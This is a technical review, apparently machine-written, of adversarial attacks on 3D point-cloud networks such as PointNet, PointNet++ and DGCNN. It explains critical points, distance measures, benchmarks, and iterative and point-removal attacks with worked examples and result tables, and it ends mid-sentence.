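# Adversarial attacks on 3D point-cloud networks in face recognition and self-driving perception

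## How networks read point clouds, and what an attack on them is

A 3D point cloud is an unordered set of points, given by x, y and z coordinates, that samples the surface of an object or a scene. Self-driving cars, robots and some face-recognition systems record what they sense in this form. Neural networks then use the points to classify an object, identify a face or work out how far away a car is. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the points so that the network makes a mistake that a person looking at the same shape would not. The study of such attacks began with photographs, after Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could mislead a classifier, and it spread to point clouds a few years later.

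### Where the points come from

LiDAR works by timing light. The sensor fires a short laser pulse in a known direction, waits for the reflection and computes the distance from the delay: a pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away. Distance and direction together fix one point, and a sweep over many directions, many times a second, yields a cloud of the whole surroundings. (The sensor cannot easily tell its own returning light from someone else's, which is the opening for LiDAR spoofing.)

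A structured-light depth camera works at short range. A projector throws a known pattern of dots or stripes onto a surface, and a camera mounted slightly to one side photographs it. The pattern's position in the photograph depends on how far away the surface is, so triangulation gives a depth for each pixel. Some 3D face-recognition systems use this method, and attackers have targeted the projected light.

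A single scan from either sensor covers only the surfaces that faced it, so *3D ShapeNets* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2014) calls such data 2.5D. The points are also unevenly spaced, and *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) lists perspective, distance from the scanner and motion among the causes.

### The same small network for every point

Unlike the pixels of a photograph, which have fixed positions in a grid, the points in a point cloud have no inherent order. A file has to list them in some order, but that order means nothing. The N points of a chair can be listed in N! ways, and a network needs to give the same answer for all of them.

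One way around the problem is to divide space into a grid of small cubes and record which cubes the object fills. Wu and colleagues used a grid of 30 × 30 × 30. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, object that such grids use a lot of memory and lose fine detail. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, compared three ways to build a network that takes the raw points. The first is to sort the points, but a stable sort would have to lay three-dimensional space out along a line while keeping neighbours together, which no ordering does in general. The second is to train a recurrent network, which reads the points one after another, on shuffled lists in the hope that it learns to ignore the order. The third is to use a symmetric function, such as a sum or a maximum, whose result does not depend on the order of its inputs.

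On a standard test of 40 object classes, an ordinary network on unsorted points reached 24.2% accuracy, and 45.0% on sorted ones. The recurrent network reached 78.5%. Averaging over the points gave 83.8% and taking the maximum gave 87.1%, so PointNet takes the maximum. In symbols,

$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}) = \gamma\Big(\max_{i=1,\dots,n} h(x_i)\Big).$$

Here *h* is a small network that turns each point's three coordinates into 1,024 numbers, or features, using the same weights for every point. For each feature, PointNet keeps only the largest value across all points. This step is called max pooling, and the resulting 1,024 values form the global feature of the shape. A second network, γ, turns the global feature into one score per class. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) points out that DeepSets, another network for unordered sets, has similar components but sums the features instead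 of taking their maximum. The full PointNet also has two small alignment networks, which are meant to bring the input and its features into a standard pose. They raise the accuracy to 89.2%.

### Critical points, worked by hand

Every pooled feature takes its value from one point, or from several that tie. Qi, Su and colleagues call the points that supply the maxima the critical points. Four points and three features are enough to show why they matter to an attacker. To keep the arithmetic visible, let the three features simply be the three coordinates:

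| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | **0.8** | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.7** |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A, B and C are critical, but D is not. Suppose the final stage outputs "chair" when the first pooled feature exceeds the third by more than 0.15, and "table" otherwise. The difference is 0.2, so the output is "chair".

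Moving D by 0.05 along every axis, to (0.45, 0.45, 0.35), changes no maximum, so the global feature stays at (0.9, 0.8, 0.7), as it would if D were deleted. Moving A by 0.1 along the first axis changes the global feature to (0.8, 0.8, 0.7), which shrinks the difference to 0.1 and flips the answer to "table". Deleting A lowers the first feature even further, to D's 0.4. Adding a point can also flip the answer, but only if one of its features exceeds the original maximum. A point at (0.2, 0.2, 0.95) would flip it, while any number of new points with features below (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) would have no effect.

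Qi, Su and colleagues prove more generally that every shape has a critical set and a larger "upper-bound" set, and that any cloud containing the first and lying within the second gives the same output. The critical set has at most as many points as there are pooled features. Since the usual set-up has 1,024 points and 1,024 features, the theorem alone would allow every point to be critical. Their plots, however, show a sparse critical set that is roughly the skeleton of the object.

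They expected this to make the network robust, and it was robust to random damage. With half the points missing, accuracy fell by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose the points to keep. With stray points making up a fifth of the input, accuracy stayed above 80% if the network had been trained on data with stray points. But the theorem covers only changes that leave the critical points alone, and an attacker has no reason to do that. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) makes this objection and supports it with successful attacks, some of which target the critical points directly. Someone who has the network can find those points easily because, in the plain architecture, the gradient (the direction and rate at which the output changes as each coordinate moves) is zero at every point that supplies no maximum.

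### What neighbourhoods add

PointNet processes each point separately until the pooling step, so it does not directly measure how a point relates to its neighbours, such as whether the point lies on a flat panel or a sharp edge. Its two best-known successors add such a measure.

PointNet++ processes a point cloud in levels. At each level it picks a spread-out subset of points by repeatedly adding the point farthest from those already chosen. It then gathers the neighbours within a fixed radius of each chosen point and runs a small PointNet on each group, with coordinates measured from the group's centre. The output is a smaller set of points with richer features, and the next level repeats the procedure on that set. Qi, Yi and colleagues also dropped points at random during training to prepare the network for sparse scans. With this training, the network lost less than one percentage point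 of accuracy when the input shrank from 1,024 points to 256.

The Dynamic Graph CNN (DGCNN) of Wang and colleagues links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and computes a feature for each link from the point's position and the offset to the neighbour. The point's new feature is the maximum over its links. The network then finds new neighbours by similarity of features instead of distance in space, so in the deeper layers the legs of a table can become neighbours although they stand far apart. On the 40-class test, Wang and colleagues report 92.9% for DGCNN, against 90.7% for PointNet++ and 89.2% for PointNet.

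In the toy example, point D had no effect on PointNet's output because it supplied no maximum. In a network that uses neighbourhoods, such a point can still affect the output, because it may be a neighbour of a point that does supply a maximum, and moving it can alter that neighbour's features. In DGCNN, moving it can even change which points count as neighbours.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network misjudge it, though a person would still judge it correctly. The network under attack is called the victim model. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "table" for a chair, while in an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do.

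Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the victim model's structure and weights, and so can compute its gradient. A black-box attacker can at most see its outputs. Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, call everything in between grey-box. An attacker without access to the victim can build an adversarial example against another network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim. All of these attacks happen after training. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*, distinguish them from poisoning and backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training.

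Two measures recur in the results. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, or any wrong answer if the attack is untargeted. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The two need not add up to 100%. If a targeted attack aims for "table" but produces "lamp", the attack has failed, but the model has still made an error. The rates may also cover different sets of inputs. If a model classifies 90% of clean shapes correctly and an attack breaks 80% of those, robust accuracy over the whole test set is 18%.

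Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, ran eleven untargeted white-box attacks against undefended networks on the 40-class test. Average robust accuracy was 6.0% for PointNet, 14.6% for DGCNN and 41.4% for PointNet++. PointNet++'s accuracy ranged from 84.4% under an attack that adds points to 1.8% under one that shifts them relative to the surface. Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *PointDP*, found mostly 0% robust accuracy for undefended networks, including PointNet++, under 200-step shifting attacks. Robust accuracy depends on the attack and its settings as well as the model, so a figure quoted for the model alone is not very informative.

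### Measuring the size of a change

The definition of an adversarial example contains a person, but researchers seldom ask one. They put a limit on the size of the change instead, or make the attack keep it small. Write *p* for a point of the original cloud *P* and *p′* for a point of the altered cloud *P′*. If the attack only shifts points, each has a known partner, and two ordinary norms apply:

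$$D_2=\Big(\sum_i \lVert p_i-p'_i\rVert_2^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad D_\infty=\max_i\,\max\big(|x_i-x'_i|,\,|y_i-y'_i|,\,|z_i-z'_i|\big).$$

The L2 distance adds up all the movement. The L-infinity distance is the largest change in any single coordinate. Neither works once the attacker adds or removes points, because the partners are gone. The Chamfer and Hausdorff measures match each point to the nearest one in the other cloud:

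$$D_C=\sum_{p'\in P'}\min_{p\in P}\lVert p-p'\rVert_2^2+\sum_{p\in P}\min_{p'\in P'}\lVert p-p'\rVert_2^2,\qquad D_H=\max_{p'\in P'}\min_{p\in P}\lVert p-p'\rVert_2^2.$$

Chamfer sums the squared gaps in both directions (many authors divide by the number of points), while Hausdorff takes only the largest gap. The Hausdorff formula above measures only from altered points to originals. It therefore gives zero for any attack that only deletes points, because every remaining point coincides with an original. Naderi and Bajić print the formula in one direction and describe it in the other, so anyone comparing Hausdorff figures across papers should check which direction each paper uses.

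Two changes to a cloud of 1,024 points inside a sphere of radius 1 show how much the measures of a change's size can disagree. The first moves every point by 0.01 along some axis, which is less than the random jitter that Qi, Su and colleagues add in ordinary training. The second moves a single point 0.32 straight off the surface into empty space.

| Measure | All points move 0.01 | One point moves 0.32 |
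|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| L-infinity | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Chamfer, averaged | about 0.0002 | about 0.0001 |
| Hausdorff, squared | about 0.0001 | about 0.1 |

L2 distance is the same for both changes. Chamfer distance is smaller for the floating point, even though that is the change anybody would spot. L-infinity and Hausdorff distances are larger for the floating point, but they would barely change if a hundred points floated off instead of one.

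A deeper problem with these distance measures is that people look at surfaces, not individual points. Sliding points along a flat tabletop increases the L2 distance but leaves the table looking the same. A slight ripple is visible on that tabletop but not in the leaves of a potted plant, so HiT, a recent attack described by Jung and colleagues, hides its changes in geometrically complicated regions. Rotating a chair by thirty degrees produces a large change in all four measures, though it is still plainly a chair, while removing the handle from a cup may barely change the Chamfer distance. Naderi and Bajić add that people have little practice in looking at point clouds, so they may miss a change simply because it is in one.

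Sun and colleagues avoid Chamfer and Hausdorff for a different reason. They write that neither is a formal distance, because the value between two clouds can be greater than the sum of their values to a third. This is true of Chamfer and of the squared Hausdorff measure above, but not of the unsquared, two-way Hausdorff distance. It is a fair reason to prefer L2 and L-infinity when setting a firm limit, but it does not mean that they better match what a person sees.

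### The test sets, and what they leave out

Most of the evidence on shape classifiers comes from ModelNet40, the 40-class test behind the accuracies above. It holds 12,311 computer-drawn (CAD) models, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. *Volumetric and Multi-View CNNs for Object Classification on 3D Data* (2016) reports that the parent collection, ModelNet, had 127,915 models in 662 categories. Wu and colleagues built ModelNet by downloading models from the web. They paid online workers to throw out wrong labels, then removed stray items such as floors and bystanders by hand until each file held one object. Experimenters usually sample 1,024 points evenly over a model's surface and scale the result to a standard size. The resulting point cloud covers all sides of the object, with no noise and nothing next to it.

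ShapeNet is larger and just as clean. Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues (2015) indexed more than three million models from online repositories, sorted 220,000 of them into 3,135 categories, and began adding labels for parts, symmetry and a consistent upright pose. Researchers often use a subset of about 51,000 objects in 55 categories.

ScanObjectNN is the exception, because its objects are real. Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, cut 2,902 objects in 15 classes out of indoor scans, with the holes, noise and bits of neighbouring furniture that scans contain. They then tested networks trained on ModelNet40 on the 11 classes that the two sets share, with the background removed:

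| Network | Tested on ModelNet40 | Trained on ModelNet40, tested on ScanObjectNN | Trained and tested on ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.2% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| PointNet++ | 90.7% | 43.6% | 84.3% |
| DGCNN | 92.2% | 49.3% | 86.2% |

These figures are for the easiest version of ScanObjectNN, with cleanly cut-out objects. On the hardest version, where the box around each object is shifted, turned and rescaled, the networks trained on CAD models drop to between 31% and 37%. Moving from CAD models to scanned objects was enough to halve the accuracy without any attack, so an attack's success rate on ModelNet40 is weak evidence about a sensor in use unless it also holds on scanned objects.

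Road scenes differ even more from the benchmarks. The 15 classes of ScanObjectNN are indoor things such as beds, sinks and doors, and each object is already cut out. A car's LiDAR captures the whole street at once, from one side, with fewer points on more distant objects, and the software has to find the objects before it can name them. Uy and colleagues mention one set of objects captured by LiDAR in the streets of Sydney, but with 631 objects in 26 categories it is too small to train on. A face recogniser has to tell people apart by small differences within a single category, whereas a shape classifier only has to tell a chair from an aeroplane.

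### Three kinds of attack

Attacks can be grouped by how they produce the adversarial cloud. An iterative attack starts from a real cloud and shifts its points in many small steps, guided by the victim model's gradient. A point-transformation attack removes points, adds new ones or rotates the shape. A generative attack uses a second network, trained in advance to produce adversarial clouds. These attacks need different measures of how much the cloud has changed, because L2 and L-infinity distances assume a one-to-one match between the original and adversarial points.

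These categories overlap. An attack that adds a few points and then refines their positions by gradient is a transformation in its effect and iterative in its method. Other authors classify attacks differently. Jung and colleagues divide them by whether they add, drop or shift points, which leaves no separate category for attacks that use a generator. Naderi and Bajić classify attacks by method and also by whether the changed points lie on or off the object's surface, what the attacker knows, and whether the attack is targeted. Li and colleagues' main distinction is between 2D and 3D attacks, based on the data that the victim model takes in. By that rule, the well-known 3D-printed turtle that fooled an image classifier counts as a 2D attack, because the network received a photograph.

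## Shifting points step by step: iterative attacks on shape classifiers

Iterative attacks work because many tiny shifts add up. Suppose a network scores a cloud of 1,024 points 0.5 higher as a chair than as a table. Suppose also that 400 of the points carry a gradient of size 0.15, so that moving one of them a small distance *d* in its most harmful direction cuts the chair's lead by 0.15 × *d*. If each of the 400 moves by 0.01, the lead falls by

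$$400 \times 0.15 \times 0.01 = 0.6,$$

which is enough to overturn the margin of 0.5. In an object scaled to a radius of 1, a shift of 0.01 is hard to see, and the L2 distance of the whole change is only 0.2. A single point would have to move 4 to do the same damage, which is twice the width of the object.

The sum is only an estimate, because the gradient describes the network at the points' current positions. Once a critical point has moved far enough, another point supplies the maximum in its place and the gradient changes. An iterative attack therefore moves the points a little, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, while others fix a limit on the change in advance and disrupt the classifier as much as they can within it.

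### The smallest change that works

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, presented what they believed to be the first effective attacks on networks that take 3D points directly as input. They attacked PointNet, partly because of its reputation for withstanding noise and missing points. They trained it on ModelNet40, picked 25 test objects from each of the ten largest classes, and tried to make it misclassify every object as each of the other nine classes, for a total of 2,250 targeted attacks.

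The method comes from an attack that Carlini and Wagner had devised for images. It searches for the altered cloud *x′* that minimises

$$f(x')+\lambda\,D(x,x'),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(0,\ \max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x')-Z_t(x')\Big).$$

Here *Z_i* is the network's raw score for class *i*, *t* is the class the attacker wants, and *D* is the L2 distance from the original cloud. The term *f* measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes. In the example above, with "table" as the target, *f* starts at 0.5. It reaches zero when the table's score equals the chair's. From then on only the distance term matters, so the search starts moving the points back towards their original positions.

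The weight λ sets how heavily the search penalizes distance. The attack fails if λ is too large, because the points hardly move, but a λ that is too small lets the attack succeed with an obvious change. Xiang and colleagues ran a ten-step binary search over λ for each attack and kept the successful cloud with the smallest distance.

All 2,250 attacks succeeded. The L2 distance averaged 0.30, with 0.09 for the easiest pair of classes and 0.47 for the hardest. About 80% of the points moved by less than 0.005, and most of the others by less than 0.03. A fifth of the points therefore accounted for more than three quarters of the total squared movement, as expected from a network that takes maxima, where some points matter far more than others.

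Xiang and colleagues describe this as 100% success within an acceptable perturbation budget, but they set no budget beforehand. The search could move the points as far as necessary, and they judged the result acceptable afterwards, from the distances and from pictures. The 100% therefore means that every object they tried has a nearby point cloud that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong class, and the distance measures how near. The adversarial clouds were also fragile, because the search stops where two classes tie and so leaves them at the edge of one particular network's decision. When Xiang and colleagues retrained PointNet from different starting weights, only 5.5% of the shifted clouds fooled it.

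### Steps of a fixed size

Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, started from a cheaper attack on images, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x),y)\big).$$

*J* is the training loss, which grows as the network becomes less sure of the correct class *y*. The sign function keeps only the direction of each coordinate's gradient, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. This works well for pixels but is an awkward restriction for points in space, because a point whose three coordinates all have nonzero gradients can move only towards one of the eight corners of a small cube.

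Liu and colleagues therefore tried two other ways to scale the step. One divides each point's gradient by its own length, so that every point with a gradient moves the same distance ε in whatever direction does most harm. The other divides the gradient of the whole cloud by its total length:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x J}{\lVert\nabla_x J\rVert_2}.$$

One of the two attacks fixes the total L2 distance and lets points with a large gradient move further than the rest. The iterative versions of both attacks take ten smaller steps and recompute the gradient before each one.

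They also tested a saliency attack, which at each of ten steps picks the single most influential point and shifts its coordinates by 0.5. All the attacks were untargeted, and Liu and colleagues counted only objects that the network had classified correctly to begin with:

| Attack | Success, PointNet | Success, PointNet++ | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, whole cloud scaled | 58.8% | 36.5% | 1.0 |
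| Ten steps, whole cloud scaled | 90.1% | 96.4% | 0.6 |
| Ten steps, long shifts clipped | 77.0% | 91.2% | 0.4 |
| Ten steps, points kept on the surface | 26.0% | 24.5% | 0.2 |
| One step, each point scaled | 40.0% | 31.0% | 1.2 |
| Ten steps, each point scaled | 88.1% | 96.6% | 0.7 |
| Saliency, one point at a time | 56.4% | 9.8% | 2.6 |

(The success rates are for ModelNet40. The distances are for PointNet on an easier subset of 16 classes.)

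The ten-step attack was more successful than the one-step attack on both networks and changed the cloud less. The one-step attack with per-point scaling moves every point that has a gradient by 0.05, so its L2 distance of 1.2 suggests that about 576 points moved. That is over half of the 1,024 points, and more than the 400 in the example at the start of this section.

By moving at most ten points a long way, the saliency attack fooled PointNet more than half the time but PointNet++ less than a tenth of the time. Liu and colleagues think this is because PointNet++ groups nearby points, so a point moved far from its neighbours has little influence.

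### What the projection does

Projected gradient descent adds a correction after each step. If a step takes the cloud outside the permitted range, the attack moves it to the nearest permitted position before going on:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x_k+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,\frac{\nabla_x J(f(x_k),y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(f(x_k),y)\rVert_2}\Big).$$

Here *n* is the number of steps and Π is the projection. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, Π reduces a coordinate's shift of 0.06 to 0.05. With an L2 limit, it shrinks all the shifts by the same factor until their combined L2 norm is within the limit. The projection lets an attack keep searching along the edge of the permitted range over many steps. Without it, the attack could drift as far as the steps add up to.

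On 3D shapes, the permitted range can be the surface itself. The CAD models in ModelNet40 consist of flat triangles, so Liu and colleagues moved each shifted point straight back onto the plane of the triangle it came from:

$$p_{\text{new}}=p'-\vec n\,\big[\vec n\cdot(p'-t_1)\big],$$

where *n⃗* is the unit vector perpendicular to the triangle and *t₁* is one of its corners. Take a point on a level tabletop whose step is 0.03 sideways and 0.04 upwards. The projection removes the upward part and leaves a slide of 0.03. If the slide carries the point past the edge of its triangle, the attack stops it at the edge.

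This version changes only how densely the points cover each part of the object and leaves its shape intact. It still fooled both networks about a quarter of the time, and larger steps raised that to between 30% and 40%. The classifiers evidently respond to point density as well as shape, even though density depends on how the object was sampled and not on what it is.

A follow-up, *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019), allowed points to move up to 0.05 off the surface. The attack then succeeded on 89.8% of objects against PointNet and 98.8% against PointNet++, but only 34.5% against DGCNN. It also took 20 steps instead of ten, so moving points off the surface may not explain the whole gain.

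### Are point clouds easier to defend than images?

Liu and colleagues concluded from their first experiments that point-cloud classifiers are easy to attack but also easier to defend than image classifiers. They gave three reasons why defense is easier. First, clean clouds cover a surface evenly, so a stray point is more suspicious than an odd pixel. Second, a defender can delete suspicious points without destroying the shape. Third, the attack doesn't move points that supply no maximum to the network's max-pooling layer, so those points can take over when the defender deletes the ones that moved. On the 16-class subset, deleting outliers cut the success rate of the ten-step whole-cloud attack on PointNet from 74.2% to 16.2%.

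Xiang and colleagues had reached a similar view with a different test. They attacked LeNet, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits, then converted the altered images into point clouds and gave them to PointNet. At an attack strength that cut LeNet's accuracy to 12.0%, PointNet scored 94.1%. But because the attack was aimed at LeNet, the test measures how well it transferred and gives little evidence of how PointNet would cope with an attack made for it. Most of the gain also came from rounding every pixel to black or white during the conversion, which was enough to bring LeNet's accuracy back up to 75.4%.

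The evidence that point clouds are easier to defend than images comes from attacks that were not designed to get past the defence, and Liu and colleagues did not run the same tests on an image classifier. Their follow-up weakened the conclusion within the year. With 100 steps and a larger limit, the ordinary gradient attack got past outlier removal on PointNet 56.9% of the time, on all 40 classes. An attack that pulls whole neighbourhoods of points towards moving centres, and so leaves no stray points to delete, got past it 84.7% of the time. The three reasons still describe real differences between points and pixels, but the advantage they give is against attacks that rely on stray points.

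### Why the early attacks left stray points

Most early attacks relied on outliers, points moved far from the object's surface. Scaling the step over the whole cloud moves the points with the largest gradients furthest, and in a max-pooling network a few points can have much larger gradients than their neighbours. An average distance penalty, such as Chamfer, does little to keep these points near the surface. *Hide in Thicket* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adds that these attacks move each point independently of the others. When an object is hard to misclassify, a few points move far away while the rest stay in place.

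The simplest remedy is to cap each point's shift at the average spacing between neighbouring points. This is the version with clipped shifts in the table above. The cap weakened the attack by 13 percentage points on PointNet and 5 on PointNet++.

Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, penalised isolation directly. For each point *p* of the altered cloud, they computed the average squared distance to its *k* nearest neighbours, and added up the values that exceeded a threshold:

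$$D_K=\frac1n\sum_{p} w_p\,d_p,\qquad d_p=\frac1k\sum_{q\in \mathrm{kNN}(p)}\lVert p-q\rVert_2^2.$$

The weight *w_p* is 1 if *d_p* is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. If a point's neighbours are normally about 0.05 away, *d_p* is 0.0025. Lifting the point 0.32 off the surface raises *d_p* to about 0.105, roughly forty times as much. A patch of points that moves together adds almost no penalty, so the attack also needs a Chamfer term to keep the patch near the original surface. Tsai and colleagues also capped each shift at 0.1 and blocked moves into the interior of the object, where a scanner could not detect the points.

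Tsai and colleagues wanted adversarial objects that they could print, so they tested whether their attacks still worked after the shape was resampled. Their untargeted attacks on PointNet++, using 120 objects from six classes, succeeded almost every time. They then rebuilt a solid surface from each altered cloud and took new points from it. The success rate was 95% when they took the points closest to the adversarial ones, but averaged 50% when they took points at random, ranging from 92.5% for bottles to 15.6% for monitors. Much of the effect had therefore depended on the exact positions of the points, which fits the finding that a change of density alone can fool the same networks. They also printed and rescanned ten objects, and seven still fooled the network.

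### Hiding the change in the surface

A bump in a smooth surface can be obvious even if no point strays far from its neighbours. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, therefore added a curvature term to the objective. Their attack, GeoA3, penalises Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance and changes in local curvature together. The curvature measure at a point *p* is the average, over its neighbours *q*, of

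$$\Big|\Big\langle \frac{q-p}{\lVert q-p\rVert_2},\ \vec n_p\Big\rangle\Big|,$$

where *n⃗_p* is the direction perpendicular to the surface at *p*. On a flat tabletop every neighbour lies at right angles to that direction, so the measure is zero. Lift *p* by 0.03 while its neighbours stay 0.04 away, and it jumps to 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 (if the estimated direction stays vertical). The same lift on a crumpled surface, where the measure is high already, would change it less.

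GeoA3 lets each point move in any direction and relies on the penalty to discourage bad moves. Two later attacks restrict the direction itself, in opposite ways. One, *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021), moves points only perpendicular to the surface, which keeps neighbouring points in the same arrangement relative to one another. It reports a smaller curvature change than GeoA3's, although its objective has no curvature term.

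The shape-invariant attack of Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, does the reverse and slides each point along the surface. It turns the coordinate system at each point so that the third axis is perpendicular to the surface, computes the gradient (*g₁*, *g₂*, *g₃*) in those coordinates, and sets *g₃* to zero. A small move at angle θ within the tangent plane then changes the loss at a rate of *g₁* cos θ + *g₂* sin θ. The largest value this can take is

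$$s=\sqrt{g_1^2+g_2^2},$$

which Huang and colleagues use as the point's sensitivity. A point with gradient (0.09, 0.12, 0.20) has a full gradient of 0.25 and a sensitivity of 0.15, so staying in the plane costs the attacker 40% of the effect of each small step. On a flat panel the shape does not change at all. On a curved surface the point lifts off slightly: a slide of 0.05 along the tangent of a ball of radius 0.5 leaves it 0.0025 above the ball.

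Lou and colleagues took another approach in HiT-ADV, the attack mentioned earlier that hides its changes in complicated regions: they let the shape itself change. Each point gets one score for its influence on the classification and another for how much the curvature varies around it. The attack adds the two scores and chooses a spread of high-scoring points as centres. It then moves the centres and carries the surrounding points along smoothly. If centre *i* moves by δ*ᵢ*, point *p* moves by a weighted average of all the centres' shifts:

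$$p' = p+\frac{\sum_i G_i(p)\,\delta_i}{\sum_i G_i(p)},\qquad G_i(p)=e^{-\lVert c_i-p\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}.$$

Nearby points get almost the same shift, so none of them breaks away from the others. But because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, points far from every centre also move, and with a single centre the whole object would slide sideways. The penalties on the size of the shifts therefore have to help keep the change local.

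To compare attacks fairly, Lou and colleagues tuned ten of them until each succeeded at least 96% of the time, then measured how much each had disturbed the cloud. These are some of the results for PointNet on ModelNet40, where lower values are better:

| Attack | Success | Change in curvature variation | Neighbour distance (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, L2 penalty | 100% | 0.95 | 0.74 |
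| Liu and colleagues, gradient steps | 99.7% | 1.65 | 0.79 |
| Tsai and colleagues, neighbour penalty | 99.7% | 2.31 | 0.61 |
| GeoA3 | 100% | 1.71 | 0.72 |
| Shape-invariant attack | 99.3% | 1.46 | 1.60 |
| HiT-ADV | 100% | 0.47 | 0.74 |

The attack with a neighbour penalty does best on neighbour distance, and the one built around curvature variation does best on curvature variation. More surprisingly, the plain L2 attack from 2018 comes second on curvature, ahead of three later attacks designed to be harder to see. Lou and colleagues also show pictures in which the other attacks leave stray points and HiT-ADV does not. But they call it an intuition that people overlook changes in complicated regions, and they support it only with distance measures and pictures. A test with human viewers would be stronger evidence.

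*Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attack that adjusts the largest spheres that fit inside a shape, rather than moving its points directly. One network turns the cloud into 128 such spheres, each with a centre, a radius and some extra features, and a second network turns the spheres back into 1,024 points. The attack follows the victim model's gradient through the second network to adjust the spheres, so a small change to one sphere moves a whole region of the surface. At each step it also ignores the changes to a random share of the spheres, which stops it from relying on a few of them. Tang and colleagues report that the attack transfers better to other networks and survives defences better than earlier attacks. An inherent drawback is that the rebuilt cloud differs somewhat from the original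 even before the attack changes any sphere.

### Undefended networks in 2026

The averages quoted earlier from the tests by Jung and colleagues hide a wide spread between attacks. The individual results for undefended networks, as robust accuracy on ModelNet40, are as follows:

| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.6% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| Shift, smallest L2 (Xiang and colleagues) | 0.0% | 80.9% | 4.3% |
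| Shift, iterative gradient | 12.5% | 51.1% | 32.3% |
| Shift, projected gradient | 11.7% | 48.2% | 30.6% |
| Shift, neighbour penalty (Tsai and colleagues) | 4.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Shift, GeoA3 | 0.0% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Shift, shape-invariant | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Shift, HiT-ADV | 0.9% | 65.3% | 19.7% |
| Shift, AdvPC | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| Add single points | 0.0% | 84.4% | 6.7% |
| Add clusters | 0.2% | 15.6% | 5.7% |
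| Drop points | 36.1% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Average over eleven attacks | 6.0% | 41.4% | 14.6% |

The results differ partly because the attacks stop under different conditions. An attack that minimises distance can continue until it succeeds, which is why the L2 attack and GeoA3 leave PointNet with no correct classifications. The gradient attacks stop at a fixed limit, and some objects are still classified correctly because the attack reaches that limit before it succeeds.

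The 80.9% for PointNet++ under the L2 attack needs a different explanation. That attack moves a minority of the points much more than the rest, and the grouping in PointNet++ may reduce the effect of such changes, as it seems to have done with the saliency attack. The margin by which the wrong class wins probably matters too. Xiang and colleagues' search stops when the two classes tie, whereas Tsai and colleagues' attack continues until the wrong class leads by 15. If PointNet++ chooses different points as the centres of its groups from one run to the next, a tie can easily revert to the correct class. A lead of 15 would survive that variation, which fits the 1.9% in the same column.

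Jung and colleagues do not state any limits on the size of the shifts, and other researchers got quite different results for the same networks. In the follow-up by Liu and colleagues, 100 gradient steps fooled PointNet++ on every object it had classified correctly, but fooled DGCNN on only 42.0%. This reverses the order in the table, where PointNet++ holds up better than DGCNN. However, when Lou and colleagues tuned the same kind of attack to succeed, it fooled DGCNN 99.0% of the time.

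An average over eleven attacks also overstates a network's robustness, because a real attacker would choose the attack that works. By that standard, the three networks have nearly equal robust accuracy, at 0.0%, 1.8% and 0.0%. The weakness also appears on real scans, not just clean CAD models. Jung and colleagues ran the seven attacks that need only point coordinates on the real scans of ScanObjectNN, and average robust accuracy was 9.4% for PointNet, 43.7% for PointNet++ and 17.4% for DGCNN.

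## Removing, adding and rotating points: point-transformation attacks

Besides shifting individual points, an attacker can change a classifier's answer by deleting some points, adding new ones or rotating the whole object.

### Removing points

To delete points effectively, an attacker needs to know how much each one matters. The gradient gives the effect of moving a point slightly, not of removing it, and there are too many possible sets of 200 points out of 1,024 to try them all. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) replaced deletion with a differentiable operation, moving the point to the centre of the object. The centre is in the same place for every shape, so a point there should give the classifier little information. To test this substitution, they deleted 100 points from each of thousands of clouds, then compared the results with moving the same points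 to the centre. PointNet gave the same answer for both versions more than 95% of the time.

The score of a point at distance *r* from the centre is

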